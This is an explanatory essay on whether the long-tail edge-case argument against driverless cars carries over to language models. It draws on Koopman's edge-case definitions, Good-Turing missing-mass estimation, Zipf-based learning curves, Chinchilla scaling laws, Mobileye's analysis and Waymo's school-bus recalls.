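# Rare events in driving and in text and code: did the long-tail argument against driverless cars apply to chatbots?

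## The edge-case argument about driverless cars

A driverless car is one that software drives with nobody at the wheel. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) detect what is around the car, and an onboard computer uses their readings to steer, brake and accelerate. Engineers sort automated cars into levels. A level 2 car steers and brakes while a person watches the road, ready to take over. A level 4 car can drive without a person, but only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, places, weather and hours in which its operator lets it drive. A level 5 car could drive itself in all circumstances.

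Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now leads the business, runs level 4 driverless taxis. Its service reached 14 American cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

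Car makers and technology companies had promised something larger by about 2020. When it did not arrive, many critics gave the same explanation, that roads keep producing situations that were not in the software's training data. Some of them turned this into a general argument about systems that learn from data, and people later applied it to chatbots and coding models. The argument depends on how such systems learn.

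### Learning to drive from examples

The simplest method is to train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, to imitate human drivers. Engineers record people driving and split the recordings into examples, each pairing a scene with the path the driver took next. The network produces its own path for each scene, and a training program adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the difference between the two paths. After millions of these adjustments, the network's paths resemble the drivers', and engineers can let it control a car.

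In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo to imitate human driving, using 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. They made the task easier by giving the network a simplified overhead view of the street, with other vehicles shown as boxes, instead of raw camera images. With imitation alone, the network still got stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it, where a person would have edged past.

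Part of the trouble was that good drivers keep to their lane, so the recordings showed little about how to recover from being half a metre off course. When a network drives, each small error takes the car into a situation slightly less like the recorded ones, and the errors accumulate. The recordings also contained no collisions. Bansal and colleagues therefore created the missing examples by altering recorded scenes. They shifted the car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or left the road, so they added penalties during training to make the network avoid both. The improved model later drove a real car.

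They also described a failure that can occur even when the training data has plenty of examples of a situation. If the network is given the car's recent motion, it may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down, because the two go together in the recordings. When driving on its own, it would never start to slow. The researchers hid the past motion in half of the examples so the network had to use other cues.

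Waymo has since changed its methods. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, generates better alternatives and feeds them back into training. Waymo also trains the driving model in a simulator, using rewards and penalties for its actions. Most of the mileage now comes from the cars' own driving rather than from people's. But the training still covers a finite sample of situations, real or simulated, and the cars continue to meet others on the streets.

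### What counts as an edge case

The training distribution is the mix of situations, with their frequencies, from which a system's training data came. If engineers collect data only on sunny days, the mix contains no rain, however many hours they record. A system can succeed on a rare case through coverage, where the training data contained that case or a near copy of it, or through generalisation, where the data did not contain the case but the system uses what it shares with other cases.

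Gary Marcus, a psychologist who founded a machine-learning company and has long criticised the field, showed in 1998 how narrowly neural networks can generalise. He told Communications of the ACM that he trained small networks of a kind then popular to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed systematically on odd numbers. Even binary numbers always end in 0, so no training example had a 1 in the last place. A person would have inferred the rule "copy everything", but the examples fitted the rule "copy everything and end in 0" just as well. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, so the experiment illustrates the worry but doesn't show how much it applies to modern systems.

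Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as a situation that the training data lacks or under-represents. In everyday speech the term means something odd or extreme, but Koopman's definition can include situations that people find ordinary. Ice cream trucks in winter would qualify if the data included none. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which is ordinary in the rain, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

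Researchers don't always agree on what counts as rare. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents a dataset of a thousand nine-second driving scenes, classifies night driving as rare because 88% of the scenes in an older dataset used for comparison take place in daytime. Rare here means rare in the data, even though people drive at night every day.

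The long tail is the very large number of kinds of situation that are each rare but together too common to ignore. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how rare difficult scenes are in Waymo's driving. An automatic filter searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for things such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. It kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected roughly 70% of that, which left 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,000. The figure depends on what the filter looked for, and it measures the share of hard scenes, not the number of different kinds. Waymo also has these scenes on file, whereas an edge case in Koopman's sense may be one that no log contains yet.

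Koopman uses a lottery as an illustration. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets to learn what they pay will probably find no grand prize, though the grand prize matters most. This comparison conflates the long tail, which concerns how many kinds of situation there are, with the tail of harms, which concerns the few events that cause most of the damage. A plastic bag of unfamiliar shape belongs to the long tail but may hurt nobody, and a familiar kind of event, such as a drunk driver running a red light, can kill.

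### Gaps, outliers and new combinations

Koopman's edge cases come in three types, two of which can be illustrated with training data that forms two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies in the gap between the clusters, and a system with no examples of damp roads might arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road is an outlier far from both clusters, and nothing in the data indicates the right response.

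The remaining type is a new combination of ordinary things. Any good training set contains stop signs, poles and pedestrians, but a car might meet a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The objects are the same in both scenes, but what the car should do depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground, what the person is wearing and whether there are roadworks nearby, perhaps out of sight round a corner.

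The tail is so long because the features of a scene can combine in so many ways. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give about a million possible scenes, and thirty give about a billion. No fleet will record them all. But new combinations are also the easiest rare events to generalise to, because every part is familiar. Koopman recalls driving towards a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. Something looked off, so he slowed, without needing an earlier example of that exact scene. He then realised that the dog was up on its hind legs, straining against a leash he could not see.

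Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake by a driverless car, equipment defects aside, shows by definition that it met an edge case. This definition is too broad. It would make "learned systems fail on edge cases" true whatever happened on the road, and it would make the stop-sign shortcut in *ChauffeurNet* an edge case even if the training data contained many stop signs. If edge cases are instead defined by the training data alone, we can test whether a system handles them.

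### From missed deadlines to a general argument

By the mid-2010s, many people had predicted when driverless cars would be ready. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would arrive by 2018, and General Motors planned a car without a steering wheel for 2019. The roboticist Rodney Brooks kept a list of executives' predicted dates and found that they centred around 2020 (*Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, 2018). Expectations began to fall in 2018, according to *The hype cycle of autonomous vehicles* (Bellis, 2019). In March of that year, an experimental Uber car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in the Phoenix area.

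Russell Brandom's article in The Verge, *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock* (2018), popularised the doubts. Brandom observed that nearly every crash involves something unforeseen, even though each looks like a fluke on its own. Unless the cars could generalise, they would have to "confront each of these scenarios as if for the first time", and the flukes would not become rarer. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), published the same summer, Koopman raised the related worry that, with enough different surprises in the world, driving a car until something fails and then fixing it might never make the car safe.

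In July 2020, Musk was still promising the basic functions of level 5 self-driving within the year, and he said a long tail of small problems remained. Ben Dickson replied in TechTalks' *Why deep learning won't give us level 5 self-driving cars* (2020) that these problems were practically limitless, and that a network that only interpolates between its training examples would always encounter new ones. By contrast, a person who sees an elephant in the street for the first time makes a detour without any training on elephants. Musk later conceded, in a post quoted by Verdict, that he "didn't expect it to be so hard".

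Marcus had been making the case since 2016, when he said in an interview that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything else they had not seen. A person who comes across a parade can reason that there are a lot of people around and it is best to wait. He thought the systems were "just memorizing things", so their safety depended on how closely the road resembled the training data. He repeated the point in 2023, after a driverless car in San Francisco got stuck in wet concrete. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, he wrote that more complicated domains tend to have more "unanticipated outliers", and that nobody can list them all.

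In the same essay he allowed that snow and rain were no longer quite the problem they had been, so more data and better engineering had helped with some of his own examples. His claim was that such cases keep turning up, so progress on some of them doesn't refute it. Anecdotes can't settle the matter in either direction, whether they describe a car stuck in concrete or one that handles leaves. The argument depends on how often new kinds of cases turn up and how often the system mishandles them.

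### The argument in three premises

Put in order, the case that these critics made runs as follows.

1. The domain has a long tail: rare kinds of situation never run out, and together they are too common to ignore.
2. Learned systems fail on kinds of situation that their training data did not contain.
3. The domain cannot tolerate such failures.

Therefore, more data and larger models will not produce a usable system.

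Even Waymo states in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep running into new situations as the service spreads. An operator can reduce the range of rare situations its cars meet by keeping them out of snow or off certain roads. The AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested to Brandom that governments might also ask people to be "lawful and considerate" around the cars. Brooks found this absurd, answering that if governments could change everyone's behaviour by asking, they could end most road deaths at once without replacing human drivers.

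The premise most open to dispute is that a system will fail on kinds of events it has never seen. This is true of a system that only memorises, but other systems may fail on unseen kinds anywhere from nearly always to hardly ever. Ng thought many teams' cars could handle someone on a pogo stick in a crosswalk without having seen one. Dickson reported a broader objection, popular among deep-learning researchers, that larger networks with more data would eventually reach human performance. On one version of this view, the human brain also works by filling in the space between things it has already seen. If so, working this way is not a defect in a network, provided its examples are spread widely enough.

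Waymo now also uses a model trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to bring in knowledge from outside driving. In one example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, and the model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. This is the kind of generalisation that Marcus and Dickson thought was missing. However, the example comes from Waymo itself and doesn't include a success rate.

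Whether an accuracy rate is good enough for a domain depends on the unit it is measured in as well as the percentage. Marcus said at a seminar in 2017 that 80% accuracy may do for advertising but not for driving, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017). In an interview that Packt published, he said that even 99.99% would be much worse than human drivers. If that rate is per mile, it means one failure every 10,000 miles, or hundreds a week for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. Koopman's lottery arithmetic puts the risk of dying in a car crash at roughly one in 97 million per mile. The two rates are not directly comparable, because most software failures would kill nobody, but 99.99% is clearly far from good enough for driving.

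Errors on the road are also hard to take back. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made this point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): a car has no refresh button. Waymo has a commercial interest in high safety standards, which favour a company with a long head start, but the observation holds anyway. Fewer deaths than human drivers cause may not satisfy the public either. Reducing net harm is only where the discussion begins, argues Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*

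The conclusion also covers only what data and model size can achieve by themselves, and a company may have other means. Koopman doubts that training will solve the problem in the foreseeable future and puts his hopes in remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to a car's requests for help or guide it when its software is uncertain. A level 4 taxi with such help can be usable even if a level 5 car never arrives.

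Each premise can be true of learned systems in one domain and false in another. An advertising system, for example, meets new products and customers every day and often guesses wrong about them, but the business survives because a wrong guess costs almost nothing. Marcus told his readers in 2023 that the trouble with driverless cars should remind them of chatbots. For the comparison to hold, text and code would need to have as long a tail of rare cases as driving, models would have to handle those cases as badly, and the mistakes would have to be as hard to tolerate.

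## How fast more data reduces what a system has not seen

More data will help to some degree even if rare kinds of situation never run out. How much it helps depends on how many kinds there are and how rare each one is. Koopman illustrated this with two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop.

In two hypothetical worlds, test cars meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average at the start of testing, and engineers fix the cause of each surprise once a car has met it. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

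After a billion miles in the short-list world, the fleet has encountered every kind of surprise about ten times, and with luck the engineers have fixed them all. In the long-list world, the fleet has also had about a thousand surprises, but almost all were of different kinds, and 99% of the list has yet to appear. After a thousand repairs, cars there go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

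By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, still well short of a billion. If surprises arrive at random, the chance that a given kind has not appeared after n miles is e^(-n/m), where m is the average distance between its appearances. After 271 million miles, a fleet in the short-list world would have met about 93% of the kinds and, once those were fixed, would drive about 15 million miles between surprises. In the long-list world, it would have met about 0.3% of the kinds and, even with those fixed, would drive just over a million miles between surprises.

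Koopman made these numbers up, and he left open which world is closer to the real one. His slide about real roads has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He also assumed that a car fails at every kind of surprise until engineers fix that failure, and that every fix works. He has since warned that retraining a car on an edge case may not fix the problem.

### Estimating what is missing

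The unseen share, which statisticians call the missing mass, is the probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the data so far. For surprises in Koopman's worlds after 271 million miles, it is about 7% with the short list and 99.7% with the long one. These figures are easy to calculate only because Koopman said how many kinds there are, and nobody has such a list for a real road.

The Good-Turing method estimates the unseen share from the observations alone, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, trace it to Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

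Suppose a fleet has logged 20 objects lying in the road: nine branches, five cardboard boxes, three ladders, a sofa, a kite and a car bumper. Three kinds appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next object will be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15%. This works because the order was a matter of chance, so any of the 20 objects was equally likely to come last. Only the sofa, the kite or the bumper would have been new to a log of the other 19. The last object therefore had a 3/20 chance of being new, which is a fair guess for the next object too.

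An operator could use this method to find out which of Koopman's worlds its cars were in. After 271 million miles, a fleet in either world would have had about 271 surprises. In the short-list world, about 18 kinds would have appeared exactly once, giving an estimate of 18/271, or 7%, which we already know is right. In the long-list world, nearly every surprise would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be close to 100%. The operator wouldn't have to wait that long, because after 30 million miles the 30 or so surprises in the short-list world would probably include four or five matching pairs, while those in the long-list world would almost certainly include none.

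The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. No two scenes are identical, so with fine enough distinctions every observation would be the only one of its kind. The method also assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, which is no longer true when a fleet moves from Phoenix to a city with snow. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) describes earlier work showing that the Good-Turing estimate becomes accurate, relative to the size of the unseen share, when the tail is heavy, but not when the probabilities of rarer kinds shrink very fast. The paper then proves that no other estimator can be accurate in this sense for every distribution. For heavy tails, which are the case that worries people about driving, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that hardly any method can improve on Good-Turing's rate of convergence.

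### How the unseen share falls

Koopman gave every kind of surprise the same probability. In most real collections, a few kinds are common and a great many are rare, so a Zipf distribution often describes them better. It gives the i-th most common kind a probability proportional to 1/i^β. The tenth most common kind turns up a hundredth as often as the most common one if β is 2, and about an eighteenth as often if β is 1.25. With the smaller β, the rare kinds together make up much more of the total.

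Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out what this means for the unseen share. Write p_i for the probability of the i-th kind. After n observations, that kind is still missing with probability (1 - p_i)^n, which is about e^(-n·p_i). The expected unseen share adds up the probabilities of all the kinds, each multiplied by the chance that it is still missing:

U(n) = Σ p_i (1 - p_i)^n

Kinds with a probability well above 1/n have almost certainly turned up by now, and kinds with a probability well below 1/n almost certainly have not. The border between them lies near the rank where p_i equals 1/n. Because p_i is proportional to 1/i^β, that rank grows in proportion to n^(1/β). The kinds beyond any rank r have a combined probability proportional to r^(-(β-1)), provided β is above 1. Putting the border rank in place of r gives

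U(n) ∝ n^(-(β-1)/β)

If β is 2, the exponent is -1/2, and cutting the unseen share tenfold takes 100 times the data. If β is 1.25, the exponent is -1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times the data. More data always helps, but each further tenfold cut takes many times as much data as the last, which is the mathematical basis for the worry about long tails.

Hutter, then at DeepMind, wanted to explain why the errors of neural networks tend to fall as a power of the amount of data. His simple learner stores every case with its answer, looks up the answer when the case comes up again, and fails when the case is new, so its error rate equals the unseen share. In simulations with β at 2 and at 1.1, the errors fell as the formula predicts. He called the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believed it captured a real cause of the pattern.

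For a system that does more than look things up, the failure rate has two parts:

failure rate = (unseen share × failure rate on new kinds) + (seen share × failure rate on familiar kinds)

The unseen share shows how often a system must cope with something new, but not how often it will fail. Hutter's learner fails on all new kinds and no familiar ones. A system that failed on only one new kind in a hundred would have a hundredth as many of these failures from the start. With β at 1.25, a memorising learner would need ten billion times more data to reduce its failures by as much.

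### Why noisy training makes the tail harder

Hutter's learner needs to see a case only once, while a neural network usually needs more examples. In May 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that a network needs far more when the case is rare. They analysed a small network trained on a mixture of common and rare examples. Both work at Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

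In their set-up, nine examples in ten are of one common type, which has two right answers, either of which may appear in the data. Driving is often like this, since a driver could pass a stopped van now or wait, and the recording shows only what that driver did. The other tenth of the examples follow a Zipf distribution over many rare cases, each with one right answer.

The training program adjusts the network after every example. When a rare case comes up, the adjustment moves the network towards the right answer for that case. After T examples, a case of probability p has come up about pT times, and its adjustments all point the same way. The common examples also cause adjustments, even after the network has learned that both answers to them are equally likely, because each recording shows only one answer. These adjustments point in random directions and partly cancel out, like the steps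 of a random walk. Their combined effect on what the network has learned about any one rare case grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions.

The network can learn the rare case only when the useful nudges outweigh the random ones. That requires pT to be at least about √(T/d), which means T must be at least about 1/(d·p²). If a case comes up once in a million examples and d is 10,000, then after a million examples the useful nudges have a combined effect of size 1 and the random ones have an effect of size 10, so the network cannot yet learn the case. After 100 million examples both effects have a size of 100, and the network can begin to learn it. Hutter's learner would typically have needed only a million examples.

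Because T now depends on the square of p, the exponent is halved. The share of cases the network has not learned falls as T^(-(β-1)/(2β)), and the factor by which the data must grow for any given improvement is squared.

| Zipf exponent β | Data for a tenfold cut if one sighting is enough | Data for a tenfold cut with noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
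| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 1 million times as much |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |
| 1.1 | 100 billion times as much | 10^22 times as much |

The mechanism is plausible, and it explains how a case can be in the data and still not be learned, which simple counting misses. But the calculation may overstate the noise. To show that the task can be solved, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct a network that solves it. In that network, the units that handle rare cases switch off when a common example comes in, so common examples don't adjust them. The noise should therefore interfere with learning mostly early in training, before the network has found such an arrangement, but their calculation applies it throughout.

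### The exponents of real language models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer language models as evidence that learning really is this slow. They write that under the Chinchilla law, error falls as T^(-α) with α below 0.1. If α were 0.1, cutting error a hundredfold would take 10^20 times as much data. In a companion article on Mobileye's methods, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they calculate that a ten-thousandfold cut would take 10^40 times as much. They note that their formula gives an α of 0.1 when β is 1.25.

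The Chinchilla law takes its name from a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. It is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs to predict how a model's loss will fall as the model and its training data grow. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula, with N for the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D for the number of training tokens:

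loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Both exponents are above 0.1, and a later check raised them. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The paper's own fit has exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, with a loss floor of 1.82.

The figure near 0.1 matches an older law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found exponents of 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Their formula describes the whole loss falling towards zero, although they noted that it would have to level off before reaching zero. Some loss will always remain, because the next word of a text often depends on the writer's choice. Hoffmann and colleagues represent this part with the constant at the front of their formula, so their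 exponents describe only the rest of the loss.

A floor in the loss can make learning look much slower than it is. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, if a model is so large that its size no longer limits it, increasing its training data from 100 billion tokens to a trillion lowers the total loss from about 2.01 to 1.90, or less than 6%. But the part of the loss that data can reduce falls from about 0.20 to 0.085, or more than half.

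Researchers still don't know exactly where the floor is. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to two large sets of training runs and got exponents between 0.24 and 0.34. It also tested a formula in which model size and data affect each other. On the paper's own set of runs, the new formula's average error in predicting the largest ones was 0.7%, against 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. The new formula also gives lower floors, in one case close to zero, and a slower fall in loss. Multiplying out its fitted values gives exponents of roughly 0.13 to 0.23. Videau and colleagues point out that none of their runs is large enough to show the loss levelling off, so the data can't settle how much of the loss is floor. The true exponents may therefore be smaller than Chinchilla's, though these fits still put them above 0.1.

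With Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.28, cutting the loss a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data, rather than 10^20 times as much. Nobody can collect 14 million times as much driving data either, so if the loss were a failure rate, Mobileye's practical conclusion that collecting more data is not enough would still hold.

However, the loss is not a failure rate. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, and after more training gives it 99%. Its loss on that question drops from 0.51 to 0.01, but if it always picks the most likely answer, it was right both times. A language model's loss will also never fall to 10^-4, because the floor is higher than that, but the model can still answer a factual question correctly every time.

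An average can also mislead in the other direction, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves explain. They imagine a car that fails the same way every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing traffic. The scene is so rare that it adds almost nothing to the average loss, and the average distance between failures may look fine. This is a good reason to test particular scenarios, and a reason not to judge a driverless car's safety by extrapolating a curve of average loss, as the 10^40 calculation does.

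### A world in which nothing generalises

The Mobileye result depends above all on how the right answers to rare cases are determined. In the appendix, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow these answers to be anything, and they suggest choosing each one independently at random. Knowing the answers to a thousand rare cases would then not help predict the next, so neither a learning system nor a person could do better than guess on an unseen case. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that learned systems fail on unseen kinds, which is the disputed premise of the edge-case argument.

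On the road, though, different rare obstacles can call for the same response. A car should usually slow down for a sofa, a mattress or a fallen tree, and go round it if the next lane is free. Suppose 1,000 kinds of obstacle each come up once in a billion examples and all call for that response. A system that learns them one by one has a thousand problems to solve, each with a p of one in a billion. A system that recognises what they share has one problem, with a p of one in a million. By Mobileye's own formula, where the data needed grows as 1/p², the shared problem takes a million times less data than each separate one, so the noise, though still present, matters far less.

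Hutter discussed the same gap in his own model. His formula would still hold, with groups in place of single cases, if someone could sort all possible inputs into fixed groups of similar cases before training. But he thought it more plausible that the grouping depends on the data, so that a learner with more examples also gets better at recognizing which cases are similar. He expected this to change how fast errors fall, but did not work out the mathematics.

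Mobileye's remedy relies on rare cases having something in common. *Driving The Long Tail* describes a software agent that looks for failures, identifies what they share, and then finds or generates more examples for training. One shared feature, found in otherwise unrelated pictures, is a person whose legs or head are hidden from the camera. If the right answers really were independent coin tosses, identifying shared features would not help. The two authors even call the long tail "enumerable" with the right tools, which is much more hopeful than their theorem suggests.

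Language offers a rough test of the formula. Word frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent (β) close to 1, as Hutter notes, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a β of 2 as similar to natural language. At exactly 1, the derivation fails because the probabilities in an infinite list would have an infinite sum. Just above 1, the formula predicts almost no learning. With β at 1.05, a tenfold reduction under noisy training would take 10^42 times as much data, but language models learn much faster than that.

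The test is only rough, because a word is not a kind of situation. The models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a large collection of text contains nearly all of them many times. A model is more likely to lack examples of particular combinations of words. This also makes a count of separate items a poor guide to how fast a model learns. If the model had to learn each combination separately, as in the Mobileye construction, there would be too many new ones for it to learn.

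More recent theories are meant to account for the structure of language. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two measurements of the text to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. They measure how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the tokens get further apart, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict when more of the preceding text is known. Their formula has no adjustable numbers, and its predictions closely matched the results of models they trained from scratch on a collection of simple stories and on one of Wikipedia articles. Both measurements concern relations between tokens, which a list of separate kinds leaves out.

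*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) also starts from the fact that a memorising learner's error falls as a power law with more Zipf-distributed data. It then moves from memorising to learning data built up in layers, as sentences are built from phrases and phrases from words, and keeps the Zipf distribution for the parts.

The long tail of word frequencies may well still contribute to the slow, steady improvement of language models. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling laws of language models from Zipf's law, first through the growth of vocabulary in longer texts and then through the growth of entropy, which measures how much unpredictable information a stretch of text contains. Each step needs an explicit assumption, and the paper leaves open why the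 entropy of language should grow in the required way. Even if the long tail does contribute, it doesn't follow that models fail on whatever is rare.

### Rare kinds and rare harms

The unseen share measures the long tail of rare kinds of event but ignores how much harm they do, so it can be low even when the worst events have not yet appeared. In Koopman's lottery, the unseen share is tiny after a million tickets because nearly every ticket wins nothing or a small prize, but the jackpot has probably not turned up.

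In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) focus on harm. They complain that people discuss the "long-tail challenge" without defining it. They define the curse of rarity as the problem that dangerous events are so improbable that most of the available data contains little information about them. This can be true even if there are only a few kinds of dangerous events.

Liu and Feng's explanation of why rare events are hard to learn from resembles Mobileye's. During training, a program averages over a batch of examples to work out each adjustment to the network. Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal ones, whose effects on safety training cancel out on average, and critical ones, which carry the useful information. They compare an adjustment based on all the examples with one that ignores the normal ones. Both are right on average, but the normal examples add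 random variation. If one example in a million is critical, and a critical example has on average no larger an effect than a normal one, the variance is at least a million times higher with the normal examples included. Averaging over more examples reduces the variance only in proportion to their number, so offsetting the increase would take at least a million times as many examples.

Liu and Feng propose training on the critical examples alone, but these are hard to pick out. The network needs near misses in which the car got away safely, as well as crashes, so that it sees what works and not only what to avoid. Much of a crash recording may also be uneventful until another driver does something dangerous.

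Rare harms are also hard to measure. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with about one death per 100 million miles, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(-n/100,000,000). That chance falls to 5% at about 300 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive that far without a death before its record was good evidence, by the usual 5% standard, that it was safer than people. At the human rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would bring between two and three deaths on average, but the actual number could easily be zero or five by chance alone.

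In his NASA talk, Koopman advised testing for three to ten times the distance expected between serious accidents, which at this rate means up to a billion miles. He calculated that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Liu and Feng give a range from hundreds of millions of miles to hundreds of billions.

Generalisation does not shorten these distances. A system that handles new situations well will have fewer accidents, but a lower accident rate takes more driving to measure. Even a car that never made a mistake would have to drive about 300 million miles before its fatality record could show that it was safer than a human driver.

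## Which rare events trouble driverless cars

Driverless cars have had so few fatal crashes that most of the evidence about which situations trouble them comes from lesser failures, such as driving past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and recall them. Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls are new software or new limits on where the cars may drive. It announced at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and the paperwork gives dates, counts and sometimes causes.

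A driverless car has to perceive its surroundings, predict what other road users will do, and decide how to respond. An unusual event can make any of these steps fail, and a bystander would often guess wrong about which one did.

### School buses and towed vehicles

A towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it, whichever way its own wheels point, so software that has learned how cars normally move may predict a path the vehicle can't take. In February 2024 Waymo recalled 444 cars because they might mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to the recall record *Waymo Llc*, but it had already updated all of them by 12 January. This is close to the kind of event people usually mean by the long tail.

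Ordinary school buses have caused far more trouble than odder things have. A bus picking up children flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and in Texas drivers approaching it must stop and stay stopped. The software has to recognise these signals on many different models of bus, then keep the car still even if the lane ahead is empty.

In the failures that led to a recall in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus but drove on too early. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), two rules conflicted. The cars are supposed to stop for school buses, but they are also supposed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated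 that it was blocking the bus, so it moved off to clear the way.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's engineers found the conflict in October and sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

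The violations continued in Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November the district's lawyer complained of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had reported that its updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since the last of them got the correction only on the 17th. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company brought two cars for a four-hour test. In a statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that it had collected data on light patterns and conditions, and reported "material improvement" since the software update. But two or three more violations followed, and the district's count reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation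 News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the January cases had a different cause, human error by a remote agent. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of an undivided road. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly stopped the car and requested help. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

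The district's police worried more about the repeated violations than about any single one. Human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, an officer named Pickford told the Texas Tribune (2026), but "the Waymos were not learning". Pickford added that Waymo had refused to pause its service during pick-up and drop-off hours, though it paid every ticket on time. The comparison with human drivers is a little unfair, because the 24 tickets went to a fleet, not to one driver. But all the cars run the same software, so Waymo could apply a lesson from one ticket to every car, which never happens among human drivers.

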